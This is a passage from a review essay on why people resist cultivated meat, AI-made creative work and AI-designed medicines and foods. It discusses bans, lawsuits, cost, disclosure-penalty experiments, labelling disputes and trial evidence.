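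Upside's other claim, which is still before the court, rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts infer this rule from Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade between states, and it bars a state from protecting its own businesses by burdening competitors from elsewhere. Judge Mark Walker found it plausible that Florida had broken the rule, according to Reason's *A Federal Judge Greenlights a Lawsuit*. The "save our beef" sign may have helped politically, but it is now evidence for Upside. In May 2026 the company asked the court to rule that the ban is unlawful "economic protectionism", as Minsky (2026) reports in *Fla. Lab-Grown Meat Ban Lacks Legal Basis, Producer Says*.

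Protein Report's trade digest of October 2, *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026), presents the Eleventh Circuit's decision as that week's news. The decision it describes has the same outcome, on the same legal ground, as the March ruling, so the two are almost certainly the same.

A similar case is under way in Texas. Upside and Wildtype, which makes cultivated salmon, sued the day after the state's ban took effect. On January 16, 2026, Judge Alan Albright let their claim about trade between states go ahead but refused to suspend the ban in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Ban on Lab-Grown Meat Can Continue, but So Can Challenge* (2026). The ban expires in September 2027 unless legislators extend it, so a final ruling may come too late to matter much.

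### Italy's ban

Italy banned the production and sale of cultivated meat in November 2023, with fines of €10,000 to €60,000. No company had permission to sell it anywhere in the European Union at the time, so the ban removed no products from Italian shops. Coldiretti, the country's largest farmers' association, had campaigned against what it called synthetic food and collected hundreds of thousands of signatures. It both made the moral argument against cultivated meat and represented an organised industry. The government presented the law as a defence of Italian tradition.

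EU rules on new trade barriers required Italy to let the European Commission and other member states finish reviewing the ban before adopting it. Italy did not wait, so its courts could refuse to apply the ban.

### Cost as a rival explanation

Nearly four in five Americans live outside the eight states with bans and can legally buy cultivated meat. But Christina Bakker, a meat scientist at South Dakota State University, told News From The States that it is not in normal grocery stores, and that most companies are still increasing production and trying to make it affordable. That there is so little to sell suggests aversion is not the main obstacle. If it were, one would expect shops to stock the meat and fail to sell it.

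Cultivated meat is expensive because animal cells grow slowly, need costly nutrients and die if bacteria get into the vessel. In *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (2021), the engineer David Humbird estimated that even a large factory would spend about $37 to produce a kilogram, before any shop added its costs. Ordinary chicken costs a few dollars a kilogram at wholesale. The product that went on sale at the Singapore butcher's in 2024 was only 3% cultivated chicken, and most of the rest was plant protein. It cost S$7.20 for 120 grams, or S$60 a kilogram, several times the price of ordinary chicken there.

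Investors began to leave before the American bans. Investment in cultivated meat companies fell by 84% before Florida's ban, from about $1.4 billion in 2021 to $226 million in 2023, according to the Good Food Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes alternatives to conventional meat. In 2024 it fell again, to $139 million. SciFi Foods, which was developing cultivated beef in California, closed that year. Believer Meats closed in late 2025, soon after building a large factory in North Carolina, where the product is legal.

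Cost therefore explains most of the low sales so far, but it is partly linked to aversion. Companies need large factories to bring down the price, and investors will fund those factories only if they expect enough people in enough places to buy the meat. Texas and Florida are the second and third most populous states, and Upside wanted to sell in Florida partly because large restaurant companies have their headquarters there. The later bans could easily have put off some investors, although nobody has measured how many.

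In November, the trade publication FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) still listed safety questions, halal compliance and consumer trust as major hurdles. Trust will matter more if companies bring the cost down, because shoppers will then have a real choice. The bans will matter more too. They deprive people of very little while the meat is scarce and expensive, but five of the eight have no end date and will still be in force if it becomes cheaper than chicken.

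## The preference for human-made work: art, music, writing and games

Cultivated chicken competes with a product that people regard as natural, but every novel, painting and song is artificial, whoever made it. A preference for natural things therefore can't explain why someone enjoys a novel less after learning that an AI system wrote it. That reader may miss the author's effort, a sincere account of somebody's experience, or the feeling of another person's presence.

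Human-origin preference means valuing a work or service more because a person made or provided it. It can conflict with naturalness bias. A picture that a machine painted with berry juice would satisfy a buyer who wants natural materials but not one who wants a human painter. A song played on a synthesizer is the opposite case, because the sounds are artificial but a person chose them.

### Essence and contagion

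*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) describes two beliefs behind the preference for human-made work. The first, psychological essentialism, is the belief that people and things have a hidden inner nature. The second, contagion, is the belief that an object can take on a person's essence through contact. Contact with something unnatural seems to taint a food, but an artist's contact with a work usually adds value because buyers admire the artist.

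These beliefs could explain why people in studies cited by Carson and colleagues paid more for works that had been physically closer to their creator. They could also explain why people in those studies paid more for copies with low serial numbers, which seem nearer to the moment of creation, even though copy 5 of a print may look exactly like copy 400. But collectors may also want low numbers because they expect them to resell for more.

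Other research they cite found that people prefer handmade objects even when machine-made ones work better. The preference is strongest for symbolic goods, which people choose partly for what they express. A wedding ring is more symbolic than a saucepan, so buyers should care more about whether a person made the ring. According to the essence account, a symbolic object matters because somebody put a thought or feeling into it, and most buyers don't believe machines have thoughts or feelings.

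Creators seem to share this attitude. In three experiments with 651 people, Carson and colleagues found that creators saw their AI-assisted work as less authentic and as containing less of their love than work they had done without AI.

### The same work with different labels

An AI-written story may be worse than a human one, so comparing the two cannot show whether readers care about a story's origin. The standard experiment gives everyone the same work but tells some people that a person made it and others that AI did. The difference between the two groups' ratings measures the disclosure penalty, which is the fall in a product's rating or price when people learn that AI made it.

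Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) first reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that an AI label made no meaningful difference to ratings of writing, but they reached a different conclusion after further testing, which ran until June 2024. Across the 16 experiments in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, with 27,491 participants, readers consistently rated writing lower if they believed AI had produced it. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an effect small enough for a single experiment to miss easily.

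The three researchers tried to reduce the penalty by giving the AI a name and a gender, describing its abilities and varying the kind of writing, but nothing worked reliably. Bad writing does not explain the penalty, because it also applied to five prize-winning stories from 2018 to 2022, presumably written without AI. When the researchers told some readers that an AI model had written these stories, their average score for appeal fell by 0.39 points. It fell by the same amount when they told readers that a person had written the stories using AI.

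In another experiment, Raj and colleagues asked some readers to judge a story's artistry and others to judge its objective quality. If people mainly want a human maker for symbolic goods, the penalty for AI authorship should have been larger for artistry, but it did not differ reliably between the two groups. This may have been a weak test, since both groups read the same stories.

Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no significant penalty in *Know Your Author*. They analysed responses from 254 people, who each read one of two stories of about 200 words. Anthropic's Claude wrote both stories, but some readers saw a human author's name and others saw no author.

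| Label | Average rating (1 to 7) | Typical guess at writing time |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| No author given | 4.37 | 75 minutes |
| AI author | 4.52 | 6 minutes |

Stories with the AI label scored 4% lower than those with the human label, which is not far from 6.2%. With so few readers, the result is compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the AI label to a penalty of more than 10%, so it does not contradict the larger study. Oddly, stories with no author did worst.

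Readers thought a story took far less time to write when it was labeled as AI-written. Those who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more, so the penalty might come from a belief that AI writing takes no effort. The results for one of the stories count against this explanation. If guessed effort caused enjoyment as strongly as the correlation suggests, the AI label should have lowered enjoyment of that story by about a point. Instead, readers enjoyed it slightly more with the AI label than with the human one. Perhaps people who like a story assume that it took longer to write.

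Some readers can also feel strongly even when the average penalty is small. Readers' willingness to recommend an AI-labelled story was 1.17 points lower for each standard deviation more negative they were about AI, compared with 0.39 points for a human-labelled story. Readers who were very positive about AI were about equally willing to recommend either.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports experiments that compared passages from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book by the French writer Raymond Queneau, with versions by GPT-4. Labelling a passage as human work shifted preferences towards it by 13.7 percentage points among 556 people and by 34.3 points among 13 AI models. If publishers use AI to sort submissions, an honest AI label could hurt a manuscript's chances before any person reads it.

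Alwin de Rooij pooled dozens of earlier results in *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on what viewers perceived and felt, and a moderate one on judgments related to knowledge and meaning. This fits the essence account, because who painted a picture might affect its message but not its colours. De Rooij told PsyPost (*Bias against AI art is so deep*) that the bias seemed particularly strong in online studies. He plans to test it in galleries and museums, where it may be weaker.

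PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) describes an experiment in which listeners felt less awe at a piece of music labeled as AI-made. In a related experiment with paintings, the difference came entirely from people who believe that creativity is uniquely human.

### When nobody provides a label

Most pictures online carry no reliable label, so people guess whether AI made them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied these guesses in *Beauty Is Human*, using a test that 11,123 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten took in 2024. Readers saw 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI, and judged whether a human or AI had made each one. The typical reader got 60% right.

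Readers were more likely to think a person had made a picture if it was their favourite. They judged their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other readers judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues estimated the gap at 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for differences between people and between pictures. The gap was about the same whether a person or AI had made the favourite.

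People may like a picture more when they believe a person made it, or they may assume a person made it because they like it. The data don't show which explanation is right. People who object to AI art can still enjoy it. Of the readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those readers believed that a person had made it. Those who believed this had little reason to avoid the picture, so an honest label might have changed their choice.

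Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on poetry, which allows a rough comparison between the penalty and a difference in quality. Readers who weren't told who wrote the poems rated five by ChatGPT 5.30 out of 7 on average, and five by human poets, including Chaucer and Shakespeare, 4.18. Other readers rated the poems 0.81 points higher when the experimenters credited them to named poets rather than to AI. If the label has the same effect on every poem, honest labels would have cut the AI poems' lead from 1.12 points to about 0.3. But many modern readers find Chaucer difficult, so AI poems may not outscore other human poems.

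### AI pictures of food

In three experiments published in the British Food Journal, participants who saw an AI label on a picture of food thought the image was less authentic and had taken less effort (described in Nordqvist, 2026, *AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments*). They also expected the food to taste worse and said they were less likely to buy it, though all the purchases were hypothetical. The effect was stronger when the food carried a higher price premium.

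Part of this reaction is sensible. A diner uses a photograph to predict what she will be served, and an AI image might not show anything the kitchen has ever cooked. The more she pays, the more she loses if the picture is misleading. She can object for this reason without wanting a human photographer, and she might be just as wary of a drawing.

Some AI pictures also look wrong. In *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content*, Diel, Pimpini and colleagues (2026) asked 87 people to rate 60 matched pairs of real and AI-generated food pictures on 100-point scales. The AI pictures scored about 11 points lower for realism and 3 points lower for willingness to eat the food. In 14 pairs, the AI picture seemed more realistic than the real one, and in 11 of those 14 pairs, people were also more willing to eat the food in the AI picture. Better image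 generators could remove this disadvantage, but not necessarily the penalty for labelling a picture as AI-generated. Diel and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred AI food images only when they did not know where the images came from.

### What people pay

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. Hypothetical bias probably inflates that figure, since people like to say they support artists.

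Abel and Johnson (2025) compared opinions with behaviour in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. They gave 654 people the beginning of a short story, labelled as written by either a human or an AI, and measured how much each person would pay and how much work they would do to read the rest. The AI label lowered ratings of the story, as usual. But it did not change how long people spent reading or how much they would pay or work to finish the story, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more. The label might matter more when people choose a book in a shop, because those who have already started a story may pay just to find out what happens.

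The 864 participants in one of Raj and colleagues' experiments could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece by the same kind of author. The AI label had no significant effect on how many did.

The most thorough test is an experimental market for computer games. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran three studies with 1,025 Americans. In Study 1, 296 people improved simple games, such as one with falling blocks, by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. They could play each version before asking for more changes. Another AI model designed rival games alone, writing one set of instructions for the same coding agent with no chance to test the result.

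Each participant then played a game made by another person or by the AI, and stated the most she would pay to play it again for at least a minute instead of the basic version. A computer drew a random price between nothing and $1. If the price was below her maximum, she paid it out of her earnings from the study and got the game. Under this rule, participants do best by stating their true maximum. Someone who values a game at 40 cents but says 60 might have to pay 55, and if she says 20 she might miss the game at a price of 30.

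Customers in Study 1 offered an average of 47 cents for AI-designed games and 37 cents for human-designed ones. Conlon and Schwardmann then recruited 180 creative professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, and 549 new customers. The professionals' games got higher quality ratings than the amateurs' but still sold for less than the AI's. Customers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. Before seeing the AI's ideas, the professionals had predicted that its games would sell for 17 cents less than their own.

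Some customers saw labels showing whether a human or an AI had designed each game. If people prefer human designers, the labels should reduce the AI's advantage. Across the studies, customers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones without labels, and 6.0 cents more with them. If labels had no effect, a change at least that large would still arise by chance 79% of the time (p = 0.79). Customers could not tell the two kinds of game apart without labels, but those who saw labels remembered the designer correctly for 92.8% of games, so they had not simply overlooked the information. Telling customers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

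The result does not rule out a small penalty. A p-value of 0.79 for a gap of 0.8 cents implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents. A 6% penalty on a 40-cent game would be 2.4 cents, which the experiment could easily have missed. The experiment gives stronger evidence that any preference for human-made games was too weak to outweigh the difference in quality, because customers who knew the truth still paid more for the AI's games.

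The study also compared a person working with AI to AI alone. Raj and colleagues found that readers penalised both kinds of authorship equally. If players do too, the labels could have lowered the value of every game without changing the gap between the two kinds. A one-minute game also carries little personal meaning, so players may not have cared much who made it. Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure whether their results extend to markets with big stars, such as music and books.

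### AI-made work on sale

Sales and streaming figures cover the goods that this experiment leaves out, but they are harder to interpret. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose music came from AI, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in July 2025, while journalists were questioning whether the band was real. Some of those listeners were surely just curious. That November, a song by the AI act Breaking Rust topped Billboard's country downloads chart, but a few thousand sales can be enough to do that.

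The streaming service Deezer said in the same month that about a third of the new tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, but that they made up only about 0.5% of streams. It suspected that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. Deezer labels AI-generated music but also keeps it out of its recommendations, and most new songs by human musicians attract few listeners too, so the low share doesn't measure the disclosure penalty.

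Many people online mocked Coca-Cola's AI-made Christmas advertisement in 2024, but they were evidently a poor guide to how most viewers felt. The research company System1, which measures viewers' emotional responses, gave the advertisement the highest possible score. That does not prove that the advertisement increased sales.

### "Human-made" labels

If some buyers will pay more for human work, creators have a reason to label their work as human-made, even when it isn't. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. It allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling, and depends largely on authors telling the truth.

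Buyers can rarely check such a claim by looking at the work. In the picture test, readers mistook 42% of AI-made pictures for human work and 37% of human-made pictures for AI work. Human artists can therefore suffer the penalty merely because people suspect they used AI, and a false label can help an AI image avoid it.

In *How to deal with humanwashing?*, the brand strategist Lingala (2026) uses the term for companies that advertise human craft while quietly using AI to cut costs. One of her examples is the clothing company J.Crew, which posted AI-generated images that imitated its old catalogues. She also discusses Dior's 2026 holiday advertisement, which the company promoted as "all hand-drawn". Viewers praised it until some accused Dior of hiding its use of AI. The director, Sylvain Chomet, insisted that everything was drawn by hand, but acknowledged using "an automated interpolation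 system" for a very small part of the process. Film of the artists at work did not convince the sceptics.

Chomet's answer might have satisfied people if they cared how much of the work was human. But readers in Raj and colleagues' experiments marked down a story written with AI's help as much as one written entirely by AI. If audiences generally react this way, artists who made minor use of AI have a strong motive to hide it, because admitting it would hurt them as much as admitting they used AI for everything.

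Some customers who are happy with an AI design still want a person to make the physical artwork. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* describes Art & See, a company that turns customers' AI images into physical art. These buyers do not seem to mind that a machine composed the picture, as long as an artist paints it. Contagion, the sense that an object carries something of the person who made it, would explain this better than a wish for human ideas, although buyers may also just find a painted canvas nicer to own than a computer file.

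### Which goods should suffer a penalty

The penalty should be largest when people want a work partly for its human maker's thoughts or feelings. A widow who learns that AI wrote a friend's condolence letter loses most of what she valued in it, however well written it is. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of memoirs, love songs and original paintings. It is usually reasonable to prefer a human maker for these goods, but not to assume that the AI version must be badly written, since people rate the same words lower when they are labeled as AI-written.

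People are also likely to value pictures and texts that serve as evidence less when AI makes them, but for a different reason. A hotel guest wants a photograph of the actual room, and a shopper wants a review by someone who has used the product. A seller can reduce this loss of value for an AI-made picture by guaranteeing that it is accurate and giving refunds when it is not. A guarantee can't do the same for an AI-written review, because the review still wouldn't describe anyone's experience.

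The preference for human-made work should matter little for puzzle games, background music and stock illustrations, because people mostly use them without thinking about who made them. Ordinary fiction is probably somewhere in between. If readers valued a $10 novel 6% less because AI wrote it, a discount of about 60 cents would win back the average reader, but not those who refuse AI writing at any price. A publisher might reject AI-written novels to keep those readers, much as European supermarkets dropped genetically modified ingredients.

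Few patients expect a drug to express its designer's feelings, so a preference for human-made things should not by itself give them much reason to refuse a drug designed by AI, unless they also think a human chemist would have made it safer.

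## Medicines and food designed by AI

An AI system that designs a drug proposes a molecule, which chemists then make and test. A factory produces the drug the same way it would if a chemist had proposed the molecule. People who prefer natural drugs should therefore be as averse to an AI-designed drug as to any other synthetic drug, unless they think the designer also affects how natural a drug is.

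### One molecule, three origins

A painkiller made from simple chemicals can come from the same factory, as the same pills, whether a botanist first found the molecule in a shrub, a chemist worked it out on paper, or an AI system generated it.

If naturalness depends on content, the pill is equally natural in all three cases. If it depends on process, the prediction depends on what people count as part of the process. The physical steps that produce the pill are the same in each case, so someone who cares only about those steps should also see no difference. Someone who also counts the discovery would find the shrub's pill more natural, but would need another reason to rank the AI's pill below the chemist's, since neither idea came from nature.

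Rozin found that process mattered more than content in judgments of naturalness, but the processes he asked about, such as freezing food or inserting a gene, all acted on the material, while designing a molecule does not. Contagion should not matter much either, because the software never touches the pill, though some people may still feel it intuitively.

People could still dislike the AI's pill because they take "designed by AI" to mean new, strange and poorly understood. Good trial results could change that belief about safety. To separate it from a belief about naturalness, an experimenter would have to show each participant only one version of the pill, keep the manufacturing the same for every version, and ask separately how natural and how safe the pill seemed. Nobody seems to have published exactly that experiment.

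Ruan, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested a fairly similar case in *Cost-Cutting or Trust Building*. They showed 160 Chinese adults a box of white tea. Half read that skilled workers had picked, withered and rolled the leaves by hand, and half read that AI-based equipment had done this. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the handmade tea 6.15 for naturalness and the AI-made tea 5.91. The difference was not statistically significant, though the true difference could be as large as half a point. Replacing workers with machines changes the process far more than designing something on a computer does, so design by AI alone should affect perceived naturalness even less.

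Asking people directly gives a very different impression. FoodNavigator's *Will AI transparency be the next big CPG claim?* (2024) reports a survey of 1,040 British and American shoppers, commissioned by Ingredient Communications, a public relations firm for the food-ingredients industry. In the survey, 64% thought that food made with AI should not count as "natural" and only 12% disagreed. Respondents had to apply a rule they may never have thought about before, whereas people in the tea experiment rated the product in front of them. Many shoppers who thought the food should not count as natural were evidently still willing to buy it, since only 29% said they would be less likely to buy a product created with AI, while 26% said they would be more likely to.

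### The Cambridge vaccine and its label

To design the coronavirus vaccine pEVAC-PS, the University of Cambridge team gathered the available genetic sequences of sarbecoviruses, a group that includes the viruses that cause SARS and Covid-19 as well as many bat viruses. The team then used machine learning to design an antigen with features common to the whole group. An antigen is the part of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise. The team hopes that this one vaccine will also work against sarbecoviruses that have not yet infected people.

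In the trial, 39 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 50 received the vaccine as DNA, in a fine jet of liquid that passed through the skin without a needle. It was safe, and the volunteers' immune systems responded to the SARS and Covid-19 viruses and to related bat viruses. But the responses were modest, according to The Conversation's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026), and nobody knows how long any protection would last. A larger trial comes next.

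Cambridge's announcement says the trial proves the safety of a new way of designing vaccines. The University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new ‘universal vaccine’ technology* (2026), which is otherwise very similar, says the trial proves the method's "effectiveness". The trial cannot show effectiveness, because it was small and did not test whether the vaccine prevents infection. It can't really prove safety either, since 39 people are too few to reveal a rare side effect. A person who doubts such announcements is not necessarily biased against AI.

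The developers also had some choice about whether to call the vaccine AI-designed. The Cambridge announcement describes the antigen as "AI-designed" and says that the team used "machine learning" and that "computer simulations" designed the active component. The name of the university's spin-out company, DIOSynVax, stands for Digitally Immune Optimised Synthetic Vaccines, and the word "synthetic" puts many people off drugs. The team could truthfully have described the vaccine as based on features that natural viruses share. People who are averse to the words "designed by AI" might not object to the same vaccine if it were described differently.

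*COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance in the US and UK* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest test of an AI label on a vaccine. In mid-April 2020, the team recruited 572 American and British adults who matched the two populations in age, sex and ethnicity. Each person read a short news story about a coronavirus vaccine entering trials. In one version, human researchers had developed the vaccine. In another, an AI program had found a set of promising compounds and researchers had picked the best. In the third, the program had found the best compound and researchers had only synthesised it.

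Participants then used a slider from −1 to 1 to rate their willingness to vaccinate themselves, their children and their elders. Who had developed the vaccine made no reliable difference to their answers. They were more reluctant to vaccinate their children than themselves, and a later story that described the vaccine as highly effective made them more willing.

This is good evidence that an AI label does not always frighten people, but the result might be different now. In April 2020, people badly wanted a vaccine and none existed. Few had used a chatbot like today's, and AI had not yet become a political issue.

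Echo Group's poll had no comparison group, which could explain why it looks much worse for AI, with 23% preferring traditionally developed vaccines. If 20% of the respondents would refuse any new coronavirus vaccine, AI would account for only about 3 percentage points of the refusal. In the comments Echo Group published, one respondent would not put the vaccine in their body because chatbots make so many mistakes, and others worried about poor training data or asked who was supervising the work. None objected that the vaccine would be unnatural.

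pEVAC-PS may face more resistance for being made of DNA than for being designed by AI. Idaho's proposed moratorium on gene-based vaccines would probably have covered it whether or not AI had designed it. But it doesn't need a needle, which should help with people who find needles disgusting.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the disease without reversing it. According to its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), AI identified the protein that the drug blocks and designed the drug molecule.

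In an earlier trial, 71 Chinese patients took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The four groups had only about 18 people each, so a few unusual patients could have produced much of that difference.

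In July 2026 the company announced a Phase III trial, the large final test that usually precedes a request for approval. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, quotes the chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that the drug will be "the first and only of its kind" if it outperforms standard care and changes the course of the disease. A comparison with a placebo may not be enough to show that the drug outperforms standard care.

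Other candidates are at least as far along, depending on what counts as AI. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two Phase III trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations, so it could be called AI-designed or simply computer-designed. People also do much of the work on drugs that are widely called AI-designed. Insilico's chemists, for example, typically make and test 60 to 200 molecules before choosing one.

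In early 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used AI to search for existing medicines that might help against Covid-19 and identified baricitinib, an arthritis pill. After randomised trials, the FDA approved it in 2022 for adults in hospital with Covid-19. AI had found a new use for the drug rather than designing it. Most patients who took the pill probably never knew that AI had suggested it, and there was no noticeable movement against it for that reason.

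### What people say about AI in medicine

*How Society Feels About Breakthrough Science* (2025), one of the largest surveys on the subject, covers more than 13,000 people in 13 countries. Leaps by Bayer, the investment arm of a company that sells medicines and seeds, ran it with the consultancy BCG and the polling firm Ipsos. The survey found that 64% of respondents felt positive about AI's effect on human health. That question is much broader than whether they would take an AI-designed drug, since respondents could have been thinking of faster scans or fewer forms.

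Views also differ by country. Processing Magazine's *New research highlights public concerns over artificial intelligence accountability in healthcare* reports that 72% of Generation Z respondents outside the United States viewed AI in healthcare positively, compared with 42% in the United States. American opposition is therefore a poor guide to opinion elsewhere, and it does not come only from older people unused to the technology.

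The sponsors followed up with interviews to find out the reasons behind the answers. Some sceptics about cell and gene therapies said they would consider an established one if they were seriously ill, had few other options and their doctor recommended it. This is plausible, but Ipsos' *The Breakthrough Study* reports only 21 interviews, seven each in the United States, Germany and China. These can suggest what people consider when deciding, but they are too few to show how common each view is.

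Surveys about AI-developed medicines themselves tend to be weak. TechInformed describes two company surveys, one by the insurer QBE in Britain and one by the technology consultancy Customertimes in the United States. In these surveys, 57% of British respondents and a third of Americans were unsure about such medicines, and 15% of Americans were ethically opposed. People can reasonably be unsure about a drug if they know only that AI developed it. The 15% might include some moral absolutists, but the figure doesn't show whether they would refuse an AI-designed drug that could save their lives.

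Broader research suggests that these answers may exaggerate the problem. *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of studies on consumer resistance to AI, found that negative responses had weakened over time and were smaller in more realistic studies. When people judged how well AI performs, their aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. These are averages over many kinds of products, and opinions of AI-designed medicines could have moved differently.

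### Who decides before the patient does

A novel can go straight from an AI system to a reader, but a new drug first needs successful trials and a regulator's approval, and then usually a doctor's prescription and an insurer's coverage. The regulator, doctor and insurer can all decide without considering who designed the drug.

Trials matter most for AI-designed drugs, because most drugs that enter human testing fail, and a good prediction from an AI system does not change what a drug does in the body. Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer, write in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) that FDA approval is a judgment of safety and effectiveness, "not a prize for ingenuity." By the time patients can get an AI-designed drug, there should be as much evidence about it as about any other drug.

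That could change if regulators start to accept less evidence. Epstein and Niazi expect companies to push for smaller or shorter trials, and in some cases for no traditional trial of effectiveness. They think this is sometimes justified, for example for a near copy of an existing biological medicine, where laboratory comparisons may already answer the important questions. But they think an Alzheimer's drug that works by a mechanism nobody has tested in people needs a real trial. If an agency approved such a drug mainly because a model predicted that it would work, a patient who refused it would have good reason to be wary of AI design.

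Doctors choose most prescription drugs, and the official information they consult describes a drug's chemistry, effects and risks but is not required to indicate whether AI designed it. In the experiment described earlier, physicians choosing a drug for a patient had no reliable preference for a natural one. A patient who trusts her doctor may never ask how the drug was designed. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) also found that FDA approval increased confidence in AI. The survey was about AI used during medical visits, but approval may well reassure people about drugs too.

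Insurers care about price and evidence. In Customertimes' survey, 56% of respondents thought AI-designed drugs would be cheaper than others, but a company with a patent and no close competitor can charge a high price even if AI made the drug cheap to design. Some patients will then go without the drug because their insurer won't cover it, rather than out of aversion to AI.

These institutions can also make resistance worse. Moderna's flu vaccine met obstacles at both the FDA and the CDC, and a hostile official could similarly obstruct an AI-designed product that most patients would be willing to take.

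### A vaccine, a psychiatric drug and a cancer drug

A vaccine is the most likely of the three to lose users because AI designed it. Healthy people take vaccines to prevent illness, and people care most about naturalness when the goal is prevention. Omission bias adds to their reluctance. Parents also decide for their children, and Lima and colleagues found that they are more hesitant when they do. The effect of the AI label on its own is probably small, perhaps a few percentage points in ordinary circumstances, although one experiment from 2020 is weak evidence for any number.

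For a disease as contagious as measles, a drop of even a few percentage points in vaccination could let outbreaks spread. A health service that already has a good older vaccine can keep offering it to people who dislike the new one. The danger is greatest when the AI-designed vaccine is the only one, as it might be early in a pandemic. But fear of the disease is also greatest then, which should make people more willing to accept the vaccine.

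Some patients offered an AI-designed antidepressant would have the fear Li described, that a synthetic drug will alter their true selves. Knowing that a machine designed the drug to act on their minds might strengthen that fear, though nobody seems to have tested this. Patients also have alternatives that seem more natural, including talking therapy and herbal remedies such as St John's wort, and they have to decide every day whether to keep taking the pill. More patients would therefore probably refuse or stop taking the drug than is the case for most treatments, but mainly because it is synthetic and psychiatric. If so, almost as many would refuse or stop taking an antidepressant designed by a chemist.

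One of the first AI-designed drugs to reach human trials was a psychiatric drug, DSP-1181, which Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma began testing for obsessive-compulsive disorder in 2020. Sumitomo later dropped it because the first trial did not meet its criteria. Many AI-designed drugs will probably be dropped during testing too, long before patients have the chance to refuse them.

AI design should make almost no difference to whether patients take a cancer drug, because an oncologist usually recommends the treatment, an equally effective natural alternative rarely exists, and patients can compare survival figures. The severity of the disease seems a weaker explanation, since Meier and Lappas found about the same preference for a natural drug whether high blood pressure was mild or severe. Some cancer patients do choose alternative medicine over standard treatment, but they would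 presumably also refuse a drug designed by a chemist.

Rentosertib could be an early test of this reasoning, since its patients are also seriously ill and have few options. If it works and many of them still refuse it because AI designed it, the forecast for cancer drugs is probably wrong too.

### Recipes, ingredients and crops

An AI-generated picture of a burger may mislead a customer about what she will get, but an AI-generated recipe does not have this problem, because a cook makes a real burger from it. The ingredients can be ordinary.

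In *Would you trust an AI chef?* (2024), 201 British adults imagined cooking for guests and read the same four recipes: a standard Negroni cocktail, a white Negroni, a standard lasagne, and a lasagne with bacon and tomato jam. Half believed the recipes came from a cookbook, and half believed AI had generated them. The AI label made no difference to trust in the standard recipes, but people trusted the unusual ones less when they thought AI had generated them. They still expected the unusual recipes to taste and smell about as good, and were about as willing to use them.

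A cook has good reason to be more careful with the unusual recipes. She can spot a mistake in a lasagne recipe, but she can't easily tell whether tomato jam is a good idea or an error. Also, cookbook authors have usually tried their recipes. If this explains the result, people should trust an AI recipe more once they know somebody has cooked it.

AI can also choose the ingredients for packaged food. NotCo, a Chilean company, uses AI to find combinations of plants that taste like animal products, and has sold a plant-based milk developed this way for years. Like other plant-based milks, it competes mainly on taste and price.

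Experiments on how AI affects what people would buy have had conflicting results. Ruan and colleagues followed their tea study with studies of wine and rice wine fermented under AI control. NutraIngredients' *Move over humans* (2024) describes a South Korean study of a health food with plant ingredients selected by AI. Each of the four products has an average purchase-intention score out of 7.

| Product | With AI | Traditional or conventional method |
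|---|---|---|
| White tea | 5.49 | 5.87 |
| Wine | 4.18 | 4.88 |
| Rice wine | 4.76 | 5.21 |
| Health food | 5.17 | 4.24 |

One researcher on the health food study, Sun Ho Kim, had developed the AI tool, and participants rated leading statements about its benefits. The advantage of 0.93 points is therefore probably too large. But there is also a good reason for the results to differ. A health food is supposed to work, so buyers may value a system that can search the scientific literature for useful plants. People who buy traditional tea or wine are partly paying for craft. In the wine study, the alternative to AI was a winemaker who fermented the wine in clay vessels and cooled them with blocks of ice, so ordinary factory wine might also have done worse by comparison.

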